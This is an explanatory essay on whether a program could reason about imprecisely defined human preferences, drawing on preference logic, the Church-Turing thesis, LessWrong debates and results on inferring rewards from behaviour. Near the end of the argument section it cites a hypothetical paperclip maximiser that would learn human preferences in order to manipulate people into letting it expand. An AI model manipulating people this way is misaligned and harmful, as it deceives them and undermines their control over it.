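# Can a machine reason about human preferences if preferences are not precisely defined?

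## Preferences, abstractions and computation

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee. People regularly judge what others prefer without an agreed definition of a preference, for example when they choose a present or decide on treatment for a relative who can no longer speak. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine could do the same. The disagreement matters in practice because companies now train AI models on records of which outputs people prefer. Much of that training rests on the assumption that a system that acts in line with human preferences will also act in line with human values. Li (2026) sets out and criticises this assumption in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*.

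Alignment researchers adopted preferences partly to replace a vaguer term. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes "human values" as notoriously imprecise and says the common solution is to define values in terms of preferences. This helps only to the extent that preferences are themselves precise. Economists and logicians have worked out in some detail what that precision would require.

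### What a ranking needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison: it belongs to somebody, and it sets one item against another. Logicians usually start from a single preference relation, "at least as good as", written A ≽ B. A person strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both hold. Two conditions then do most of the work:

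- **Completeness:** for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A utility function gives each option a number, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B, and tied options get equal numbers. The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so a ranking that lacks either property has no utility function. If the set of options is finite, every complete and transitive ranking has one. One such function gives each option the number of options that it is at least as good as, counting itself. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1. Only the order of these numbers matters, so 300, 2 and 1 would work equally well.

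Infinite sets are less well behaved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* give an example due to the economist Gérard Debreu, in which a person compares bundles of two goods by the amount of the first good and looks at the second only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive. Yet every possible amount of the first good would need a stretch of the number line to itself, and the line has no room for that many separate stretches. (The main Stanford entry extends the trouble to finite sets, which is a slip, since the counting recipe always works there.)

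Utility numbers of this kind don't measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived strength of preference from how a person ranks lotteries, which are options that yield each outcome with a known probability. Their theorem adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. A person meets all four conditions if and only if she ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

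Suppose she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must be 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but under any choice of these, the step from C to B matters more to her than the step from B to A. These numbers don't measure pleasure, although earlier economists used "utility" to mean that.

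### Four flats

A tenant choosing between four flats might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be unable to compare D with any of them.

She can have this cycle of preferences without being foolish. Suppose she cares about rent, quiet and light. From best to worst, she ranks the flats A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on quiet, and C, A, B on light. If she compares two flats at a time and picks the one that wins on two of the three points, she will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

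No utility function fits her preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Anyone who wants to give her one has to reverse at least one of her three judgements, since any two of them imply the opposite of the third by transitivity.

| Judgement given up | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| A over B | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| B over C | C ≻ A ≻ B |

Each repair keeps two of her three judgements and ranks a different flat first. Her judgements give no reason to prefer one repair over another. Calling all three flats equal avoids the choice but discards everything she said.

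Flat D raises a separate problem. "Cannot compare" can't be recorded as a tie, because if D tied with both A and B, transitivity would make A and B equal, and she prefers A. D therefore needs a definite place in the ranking. Once the cycle is removed, there are seven possible places: above the other three flats, below them, in either of the two gaps between them, or level with any one of them. Since there are three ways to repair the cycle, the same person's answers can produce 21 complete rankings.

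Whether one of the 21 is the right one depends partly on why she cannot place D. The Stanford entry on preferences distinguishes three cases. There may be exactly one way to fill the gap, for instance because she has not yet seen D and a visit would settle it. There may be several ways, and the result of further thought is open. Or there may be none, because she cannot compare the options' merits on one scale; the entry's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. An observer has an answer to discover only in the first case.

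The classic argument against the cycle is the money pump. A tenant who holds flat A pays £10 to swap it for C, another £10 to swap C for B, and another £10 to swap B for A, so she ends up back in A with £30 less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying however much she has already lost, which critics do not accept. Hansson argues in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference* that preferences can guide a single choice under much weaker conditions than completeness and transitivity. If only A and B are vacant, the tenant's cycle doesn't affect her choice. If all three flats are vacant, she prefers some other flat to each one, so her preferences don't tell her which to choose.

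### Stated, revealed and idealised preferences

In practice, "she prefers" has at least three meanings, which the AI Safety Book's *Preferences* defines briefly. Stated preferences are the ones people express. Revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from people's choices. Idealised preferences are the ones people would hold with perfect information and judgement.

The tenant might tell a friend that quiet matters most, which suggests she prefers B. She might then sign for A because it is cheapest. And she might have taken C had she known that A is damp and that builders are about to dig up the street outside B. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone and leaving mental states out, so she would prefer A by definition. According to the Stanford entry, most economists have not gone that far. Li cautions that a choice may reflect a tight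 budget, a trade-off against some other value, or uncertainty. Idealised preferences avoid those problems, but somebody has to decide what counts as perfect judgement.

### What "imperfectly defined" means

An abstraction is a description that leaves out detail. Describing the tenant by her wants leaves out her neurons, just as giving a gas's temperature leaves out the path of each molecule. Most everyday abstractions work well until someone asks exactly what they cover. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* reproduces notes in which Alan Turing, the British mathematician who founded much of computer science, used the word "vegetable" to make this point. He wrote that people understand the word well enough but get into difficulties with greengrocers and microbiologists. His examples happen to cover three different faults.

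Preferences can be imprecise because they have borderline cases. Turing asked whether the lettuce he ate at lunch had become animal yet, and no moment of digestion is the obvious point at which it does. Similarly, if a drinker who likes unsweetened coffee has 1,000 cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, the drinker cannot tell any cup from its neighbour, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. No particular grain turns indifference into preference.

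Criteria can also conflict. A botanist calls a tomato a fruit and a cook calls it a vegetable, and both use the words correctly. The tenant's words and her lease conflict in the same way. Further observation would not resolve the conflict, because all the facts may already be known.

A concept may also fail to cover new cases. The greengrocer's sense of "vegetable" doesn't settle whether a virus counts as one. If the tenant has never considered a flat that monitors its occupant's health and reports to an insurer, her views on rent, quiet and light don't settle whether she would prefer it. She may form a view when she meets one, but that is different from having had it all along. A concept is imperfectly defined if it has any of these faults, and "preference" has all of them.

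### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

Turing brought up vegetables because he was worried about another informal phrase, "systematic method". The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method, which logicians call "effective". It consists of a finite number of exact instructions and produces its result in finitely many steps. A human being could carry it out with paper and pencil, without needing any insight or ingenuity.

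A Turing machine is the exact counterpart. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a finite set of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol on the scanned square determine what the machine writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a "universal" Turing machine can run the program of any other. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that an effective method can. The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent claim from a different starting point in 1936, the same year as Turing.

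Turing thought that nobody could strictly prove the Church-Turing thesis, since one half of it is informal. Some logicians now disagree, but hardly anyone doubts the thesis itself. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) cites evidence for it, including that no counterexample has survived and that very different definitions of computability all picked out the same functions. A looser version circulates among AI safety researchers. The Alignment Forum's page *Church-Turing thesis* states that every sensible model of computation reduces to Turing's.

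Neither version is about brains, and neither implies that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, a separate claim often called the simulation thesis. The original thesis concerns what a clerk can do by rote, and the tenant looking round a flat is not following a rule book. There are also only as many programs as whole numbers, but vastly more functions, so most functions have no program. If a full description of the brain needed one of those functions, no program could reproduce the brain exactly. The older Stanford edition treats whether it does as an open question about neuroscience, and Copeland (2017), in *Physical Uncomputability*, holds that the same question is open for the physical world at large.

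The gap is real, but it may not matter much here. The candidates that Copeland and Shagrir discuss are exotic, such as a wave evolving from special starting conditions that may not be physically possible, and they don't involve a brain. A program also wouldn't have to copy a person's brain exactly to judge that person's preferences as well as they do.

Turing said that, "considerations of speed apart", one machine can do the work of all. The textbook method for checking whether a logical formula is always true lists every combination of true and false for its variables. Ten variables need 1,024 rows, and sixty need more than a quintillion, so the method always works in principle but is impractical for large formulas. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a task that takes t steps on any reasonable kind of computer takes at most some polynomial in t (such as t² or t³) on a Turing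 machine. Quantum computers are the most likely exception. Even if the extended thesis is true, it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a program that reasons like a person, or have the resources to run it.

### Four tasks and two positions

"Reasoning about preferences" loosely refers to four tasks, each with a different standard of success. Suppose a letting agency runs a program on a tenant's file.

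- **Predicting a choice.** The program's output is that she will rent A. The signed lease settles whether that was right.
- **Predicting what she would say.** If a friend asks which flat she likes best, she will name B. Her answer settles it, although a differently worded question might have drawn a different answer.
- **Attributing a want.** She took A because she wants to save money. No single event settles this, since she might have wanted quiet and misjudged the street. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay from the AI alignment community, gives the extreme form of the problem: a person competently pursuing a good outcome can look just like one pursuing a bad outcome and getting everything backwards.
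- **Deciding what would serve her.** The program recommends C. That takes a view of what is good for her, and few philosophers, according to the Stanford entry on preferences, think that satisfying just any preference amounts to well-being.

Being able to predict a person's choices does not mean being able to judge whether those choices are good for them. A betting company could predict a gambler's next bet almost perfectly and learn nothing about whether placing it is good for him.

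One position holds that some program could reason about preferences as well as people do. People reason about preferences with their brains, and if that reasoning is computable, a program can reproduce it, including its imprecise concepts. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the affirmative side of a debate book, defends the premise that the reasoning is computable. It argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has been generally accepted. This leaves open the possibility that cognition is computable but does not establish it. The position also implies that the lack of a precise definition is no special obstacle for machines. A friend who is good at choosing presents has no definition of preferences either, and a program would only have to do as well as the friend, who sometimes makes mistakes.

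The opposing position, which starts from cases like the tenant's, holds that preferences are too incoherent, incomplete or dependent on context to give a program anything definite to be right about. Anyone who settles on one of her 21 rankings adds something she did not supply, and a faster computer does not change that. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and argues that saying someone has preferences is an interpretation, which observers adopt for a purpose. It feels like a fact because humans instinctively adopt much the same interpretation. On this view, a program might learn this human habit of interpretation and agree with people nearly every time. But it would be agreeing with other observers, and it would remain as doubtful as before whether the tenant herself has a ranking for them to be right about.

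## The argument that a program could reason about preferences as well as people do

The case for machines starts from the friend who chooses good presents without having a definition of "preference". It has three premises:

1. People reason about other people's preferences with some success.
2. They do so by a physical process, most of which takes place in the brain.
3. A computer can simulate that process closely enough to reach the same judgements.

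If all three are true, some program can reason about preferences as well as people do without being given a definition of them. The numbered version of this computability argument is a reconstruction, because the people who stated its parts were mostly arguing about other questions, such as whether human-level AI is possible.

The third premise goes back at least to 1955, when four researchers proposed the summer project at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. *Will AI Succeed?* recounts that they started from the conjecture that researchers could, in principle, describe every part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The computability argument needs a precise description of what happens in the friend's brain, not of preferences themselves. A photocopier can reproduce a page of Greek without a dictionary. Similarly, a program that tracked every relevant signal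 in the friend's brain would name the same present as the friend, even if the word "preference" appeared nowhere in its code.

Few people in this debate reject the second premise. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) points out that even the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for understanding, called our bodies and brains machines. Someone who thinks an immaterial soul does the judging will reject the premise, and the rest of the argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

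### How well people do it

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, states the first premise in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a 2020 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute. To anyone who asks for a neat formalism, he would point out that 99% of humans know nothing about utility functions and still seem "pretty good at inferring human preferences". This was a shorter version of an argument just made by the other guest, Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Shlegeris had argued that a very capable AI would model human values in whatever form predicted people best, so nobody would have to write down a utility function.

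Shah compared this to catching a ball. A parent could teach a child Newton's equations and have her calculate where the ball will land from its speed and angle. Playing catch with her works much better, and she learns the skill without learning a theory of it. Shah was sure that her brain does not use Newtonian mechanics to catch the ball.

But people reason about some preferences better than others. Shlegeris thought that a music enthusiast who spent a week on his Spotify history could recommend bands he would like. He was far less hopeful that a philosopher who talked to him for a week could answer hard questions about his preferences, especially if the philosopher was not human. A program that only matched people would be just as uneven. People can often guess what someone wants by imagining themselves in that person's place, but a program that works nothing like a human brain would need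 another source for the same information.

### Seventy guesses in a hundred

Suppose the tenant eats out on 100 evenings and chooses between two dishes each time. A friend guesses her choice correctly 70 times, while random guessing would be right about 50 times. A perfect simulation of the friend, given the same menus and the same memories of her, makes the same guesses, so it is also right 70 times and wrong on the same 30 evenings. If the friend wrongly thinks the tenant hates fish, the simulation will also keep predicting that she avoids it.

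An imperfect copy would do slightly worse. Suppose it repeats the friend's guess on a fraction f of the evenings and makes the opposite guess on the rest, and is equally likely to slip whether the friend is right or wrong. Its expected score is then 70f + 30(1 − f) = 30 + 40f.

| Share of the friend's guesses copied | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70 |
| 90% | 66 |
| 80% | 62 |
| 50% | 50 |

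At 90%, the copy keeps 16 of the friend's 20 points of advantage over the coin, so the conclusion can be nearly true even if the third premise is somewhat false.

A program could also equal the friend's score without copying anyone. If its 30 mistakes fell on different evenings from the friend's 30, it would score 70 while agreeing with the friend only 40 times. In Rapaport's terms, a program simulates the friend if it gives the same outputs by any method, and emulates the friend if it also goes through the same internal steps. The conclusion of the computability argument requires only an equal score, not simulation or emulation. Simulating the friend is just the simplest way to show that some program would get that score.

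*Will AI Succeed?* describes a program that composes in the style of Bach and really does write music, regardless of the music's quality. This is a good counterexample to the objection, which some people would raise, that a program guessing about dinner only simulates reasoning, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. The program's guesses are real guesses, just as the music is real music. Its score doesn't depend on whether it understands the tenant, which is a separate question.

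### Could brains do something that no program can?

The Church-Turing thesis covers only step-by-step methods that a person could follow by rote, so the third premise needs separate support. The best-known argument against that premise comes from mathematical logic. *Are people smarter than machines?* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020) briefly recounts how the philosopher John Lucas made the argument in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in 1994.

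Lucas used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that people can always do something that a given machine cannot. Suppose that a set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic is consistent, meaning that the rules never prove both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "these rules do not prove this sentence". If the rules proved the sentence, they would also prove that they had proved it, which contradicts the sentence. So consistent rules do not prove it, which makes it true. A machine that follows only these rules will never prove the sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true.

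A person can see that the sentence is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody could check that for rules as complicated as those a brain might follow. Otherwise, she has shown only that the sentence is true if the rules are consistent, which the machine can normally prove too.

The argument also has little to do with guessing which presents or dinners people want. In a 1948 report that Maguire and colleagues quote, Turing noted that these limits apply to a machine only if its users won't tolerate an occasional wrong result. The friend guesses wrong on 30 evenings in 100. Even if Lucas were right about mathematicians, someone would still have to show that guessing what a friend wants for dinner uses the same ability.

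Maguire and colleagues think that people's reasoning about preferences might draw on something like intuition. They quote Turing's doctoral thesis, which describes intuition as spontaneous judgement that does not result from conscious reasoning, and they add that intuition resists formal description. Judgements about friends are often spontaneous in this way. But an unconscious judgement can still result from a process that a program could carry out. For example, people recognise faces without knowing how, and programs recognise faces too.

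Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object on different grounds in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to Rapaport's summary, they claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour, and that no such model is possible because the brain is a complex system. Averaging over time and place loses information about such a system, and what it does next depends on more than its last step or two. They don't think an approximate model would help, since its errors would grow exponentially.

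Rapaport replies that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully or that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but most of their evidence supports only the first. Their example of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but Landgrebe and Smith give no comparable proof about brains. They rely partly on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who, they say, ruled out the revolution in mathematics that this modelling would require. A textbook on complex systems that they cite describes such systems as algorithmic.

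They also ask machines to do more than people can. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. Rapaport points out that human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. This greatly weakens the point about exponential errors. Weather models lose track of the actual weather within weeks but still produce realistic weather. A simulated friend might likewise drift away from the real one and guess more like the friend's sister, while still scoring about 70. Nothing guarantees that it would stay within the human range, so this is a reason to doubt the impossibility claim but doesn't disprove it.

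One of their more concrete claims now looks wrong, namely that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to a whole conversation. Rapaport answers that ChatGPT arguably does respond this way, although he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

Maguire and colleagues, despite their doubts about machines, note that a computable process can mimic an uncomputable one for any finite length of interaction. This helps the computability argument a good deal, because a person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime. Even if the friend's brain did something no program can do, a long enough table could list the friend's answer to every possible question below some length, and a program to look up those answers would be easy to write.

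The claim that "some program" matches people is very hard to refute, partly because it is so weak. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 strings of 20 words, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to list, and whoever filled in the table would already need to know the friend's answers. The brain is better evidence than the table, because it shows that the skill fits into an object weighing about 1.5 kilograms. The third premise, that a computer can reproduce what the brain does, is still a conjecture, as it was in 1955.

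### Is there a definite ability to match?

Maguire and colleagues also argue that nobody has defined what it would mean for a machine to "emulate" people, by which they mean matching or exceeding human capacity. This objection would apply even if minds were computable. People cannot check that a machine has their abilities if they cannot say what those abilities are.

This is a reasonable complaint about "human intelligence" as a whole. It is less serious when the friend guesses which of two dishes the tenant will order, because anyone can count the correct guesses. It becomes serious again when the friend says what the tenant really wants, or what would be good for her, because people disagree about which answer is correct.

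They also prove that no finite number of questions can settle whether a machine follows a given rule. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a sealed box always gives the friend's answers. She asks it 500 questions, gets the friend's answer each time, and passes it. She would also pass a box that gives the friend's answer to every question except one she didn't ask, and she would be wrong. Asking more questions doesn't help, since there is always one she left out. If she refuses to pass any box, she is wrong about a box that does always give the friend's answers.

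The proof is sound, but it rules out only certainty. If a program disagrees with the friend on more than 5% of some set of questions, its chance of agreeing on 100 of them drawn at random is less than 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An examiner who sees 100 agreements therefore has good evidence that disagreement is rare on questions of that kind, but she has no such evidence about questions of a new kind, such as whether the tenant would want a flat that reports on her health. The same is true when people test each other, since twenty years of good presents from a friend do not prove that the next one will be good.

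The computability argument is also about whether a suitable program exists, while the proof is about whether an examiner could be certain of having found one. Maguire and colleagues conclude that philosophers should ask how useful machines might be at particular tasks, and judging other people's preferences involves one or more such tasks.

### Copying answers and representing preferences

A more direct objection is that even if a program could give all the answers a person would give, this would not mean much. Two people argued over this objection in the comments on *The utility curve of the human population*, a September 2009 post by a user called dclayh on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI.

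One of them, probably a user called cousin_it, described a person's preferences as a graph, in which arrows between situations show which one the person prefers. Some arrows are missing and others form loops, as with the tenant's flats. Making the graph complete and free of loops means changing it, and he doubted that there was one right way to do that. The other, whom people in the thread address as Vladimir, was probably Vladimir Nesov, whose earlier remark had prompted the post. He answered that, by the Church-Turing thesis, one could build a machine that maximises expected utility and behaves exactly like a human. This stretches the thesis, but the third premise could replace it in the argument.

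No utility function over the flats fits the tenant's cycle, but such a machine can reproduce it by assigning utility to her responses instead. A response has utility 1 if a simulation of the tenant would give it in that situation, and 0 otherwise. The machine then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, as she does.

In this construction, the utility function adds nothing to the simulation. Shah makes the same point in the podcast with the example of a robot that only twitches. Some utility function over complete histories of the universe makes each twitch the best possible action. Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, accepted that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but added that infinitely many other methods could too.

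cousin_it agreed that a utility maximiser can mimic any behaviour. What he wanted was to "represent the data structure of preferences". Vladimir replied that a program can represent any data, and that the machine could even carry a detailed scan of a human. But a scan of the tenant contains her preferences only in the way that a scan of a novel in an unknown language contains the plot. Someone who has the scan still has to work out where her preferences are, and whether any one way of repairing her cycle is the right one.

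Vladimir did not think copying settled the matter either. He was apparently the commenter who called the claim about the machine "both trivial and useless", because it offers a surrogate for a person and no improvement on one. He was more interested in the difference between the answers people give and the correct ones. In his view, people's answers contain noise, and it makes no sense to define the signal as the signal plus noise. cousin_it replied that whims are all anyone can observe, and that Vladimir needed at least a conceptual way to tell signal from noise. He asked whether Vladimir also believed in an ideal market price that real trading contaminates. Vladimir said he did not understand market prices well enough to use the analogy. He relied instead on the intuition that people make errors, and said he would not want his own errors to count as correct by definition.

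He is right that people make errors. If the tenant signs for A because she misread the rent, she will say so when she notices, and her reaction is evidence about what she wanted. Her cycle is harder to call an error, because each of her three comparisons followed from what she cares about, and she may stand by all of them. Knowing that people make errors does not help anyone decide which comparison to discard, so cousin_it's doubt still applies to people like her.

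The computability argument also holds, in a weaker form. A perfect simulation of the friend gives the same judgements as the friend, so it does equally well by any standard. This is true of judgements about what the tenant wants, what would be good for her and what she will order. But if there is no fact about how she ranks the flats, then neither people nor the program can be right about her ranking, and the argument's first premise is false for that question, even though the program still does as well as people.

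### From possibility to practice

Later in the podcast, Shah said that AI systems that did what humans do now would not obviously require anyone to solve hard problems in philosophy. The host, Lucas Perry, argued similarly that people manage many of these things without solving the hard philosophical problems, so it should at least be possible to get AI systems that very approximately do what people approve of. Shlegeris replied that the argument did not really make sense to him from either of them. Shah answered that he was claiming only that such systems are "within the space of possibilities", not that anyone knows how to build them. Perry said he had meant the same.

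Shlegeris did not explain his objection. He probably wasn't denying the possibility, since he had said earlier that he expects human-level AI to learn people's preferences about as well as other humans do. He may have mistaken Shah's claim about what is possible for a prediction or a plan. If so, he was right to object, because the argument doesn't support either one.

The computability argument does not show how to find the program. A thief may be certain that some combination opens a safe and still have no idea what it is. Landgrebe and Smith's "cannot" matters here in its weaker sense. If nobody knows how to model a brain in enough detail, nobody can write the simulated friend, even if such a program exists. There may be other ways to find a program. Shah points to image recognition, where researchers got much better results when they let neural networks learn from examples which features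 to look for in a picture, instead of designing those features by hand. Something similar might work for preferences, but the reason to think so is the record of machine learning, not the computability argument.

Simulating a brain could also take too much computation to be practical. The brain is small and uses little power, but a simulation might need far more hardware components than the brain has neurons. A simulated friend that took a year of computing to choose a birthday present would satisfy the argument's conclusion but be useless. The program would also be of little use if getting its advice cost more than asking the friend.

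The program's judgement would also be no better than a human's. The simulated friend could make a million guesses overnight, but if the real friend's accuracy held up, about 300,000 of them would be wrong. Running many copies and taking a vote would cancel out random slips but not mistakes that the copies share, such as the one about fish. Some questions are also too hard for the person being simulated. Shlegeris gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city. A person may be unable to tell from the plans what the city would be like, and may answer differently depending on the question's wording. A perfect copy would have the same difficulties. A program might well do better than people, but its resemblance to them would not be evidence of that.

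Finally, the argument applies even to a program that isn't trying to help people. The first premise is as true of con artists as of friends, since a con artist has to work out what the victim wants. Shlegeris gives the example of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He says it would have every reason to understand people very well, because it could then manipulate them into letting it build more paperclip factories.

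## What can be proved about inferring preferences from behaviour

When the tenant orders fish, the friend concludes that she likes fish. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to build programs that likewise infer what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a program that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

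Methods for inferring preferences from behaviour usually assume that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. If people keep making the same mistake, the program treats the mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without an assumption about how rational a person is, even complete knowledge of their behaviour would not rule out any account of what they want.

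### Planner and reward

Their model of a person has three parts. A reward function R says how good each action is for her in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. A policy π gives the action she takes in each situation. A planner p, which contains all her skill, biases and errors, turns the reward function into the policy, so that p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to recover p and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann make inferring a person's preferences as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The observer can already predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would give no new information.

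Suppose a restaurant serves fish and pasta. The tenant orders fish when it is fresh and pasta when it isn't. At least three pairs of planner and reward function explain this:

| Planner | Reward for fresh fish | Reward for stale fish | Reward for pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the dish with the higher reward | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Anti-rational: picks the dish with the lower reward | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
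| Indifferent: picks fish if fresh, otherwise pasta | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three tenants with different preferences place the same orders as one another every evening. The rational tenant orders what she likes. The anti-rational tenant prefers pasta to fresh fish and stale fish to pasta, but she always orders the option she likes less. The indifferent tenant doesn't care what she eats and follows a rule. Her rule ignores preferences, so it would produce the same orders whatever she preferred.

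Hardly anyone would take the anti-rational explanation seriously, but her orders are consistent with it. The explanation a helper adopts matters because, on an evening with fresh fish, a helper who wants her to eat well should bring her fish if she is rational and pasta if she is anti-rational.

### Why every reward function fits

The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore its input and always produce that policy.

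Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine preferences. Doubling every reward changes neither what a rational person does nor how she ranks outcomes, so this ambiguity is harmless. Several different rankings may also explain what a rational person does in one environment, but an observer can narrow them down by watching her in others. That doesn't work if her rationality is in doubt, because an anti-rational planner can choose against its own preferences in every environment.

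A cautious helper can't avoid the problem by hedging. Suppose the fish is fresh and the helper has to order for the tenant. If fish is worth 1 to her and pasta −1, ordering pasta loses her 2. If her tastes are the reverse, ordering fish loses her 2. Tossing a coin loses her 1 on average in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, its expected loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss, so no helper can guarantee better than the coin toss.

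### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they draw a curve through a set of points, since infinitely many curves fit. They usually choose a simple one, following Occam's razor. The anti-rational tenant sounds contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule her out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument then has four steps:

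1. Anyone who has a pair that fits the policy can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes one short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a pair that fits in a few lines of code. One such pair combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. A third flips the signs in the second pair.
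3. These "degenerate" pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable has to specify the person's biases in detail, so it is more complex.

Assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the tenant does is the same trick the LessWrong commenter used to make a utility maximiser behave like a human. It implies that everything she does is exactly what she wants, even signing a lease because she misread the rent.

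Suppose the shortest program for her policy is 1,000,000 bits long, a degenerate pair takes 1,000,100 bits and the reasonable pair takes 1,010,000 bits. An observer who halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit will favour the degenerate pair by a factor of 2^9,900. More data can't reverse this, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

The first three steps depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair, which would then be the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as flipping a sign, have short programs. That seems fair, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

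The fourth step is a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable pair, and anyone who had one would have more or less solved the problem already. The paper gives evidence instead. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of these people's planners would have to include how strong this effect is in each person and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a choice problem, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. This suggests that part of a reasonable pair comes from whoever is judging it rather than from the behaviour.

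The conjecture is plausible, but someone may yet find a short theory of human error. Even then, the sign problem would remain. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, flipping the sign of the reward function and adjusting the planner to match gives another pair that fits and is almost as simple. The small difference in simplicity might still help the observer choose. If the flip added 20 bits, the observer would favour the original by about a million to one. But the proof doesn't show which pair is shorter, and the answer may depend on the language used to describe them.

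### The entropy statement

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, put the result in one line:

H(R, p) > H(π)

H stands for entropy, the average number of bits of information gained by learning an uncertain value. Suppose the fish is fresh, the tenant prefers either fish or pasta, and her planner is either rational or anti-rational. If an observer considers all four combinations equally likely, learning which one is true would give the observer 2 bits. Her order is equally likely to be fish or pasta, so learning it gives only 1 bit. If she orders fish, either she wants fish and chose well or she wants pasta and chose badly. These are still equally likely, so the observer should think there is a 50% chance that she prefers fish, the same as before she ordered.

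If the observer now assumes that people choose well 90% of the time, the same order raises the chance that she prefers fish from 50% to 90%. This kind of assumption can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call it normative because it concerns what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake.

The inequality is weaker than the theorem. It implies that the pair contains information the policy lacks, but that information might not be about what she wants. If the observer were certain that she chooses well between fish and pasta, and unsure only how she would act on tastes she definitely doesn't have, her order would reveal her preference even though the inequality would still hold.

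Gorman and Armstrong also assume that anyone who knows the planner and the policy can work out the reward function. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is "by no means a given". The indifferent planner is a counterexample, because it produces the same policy from every reward function. They exclude such cases by ignoring preferences that would not affect what a person does in any conceivable circumstance.

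### People do it anyway

The friend usually guesses the tenant's dinner correctly, and the tenant often agrees with the friend's account of what she wants. People infer preferences from behaviour every day, so it seems odd to claim that nobody can do it.

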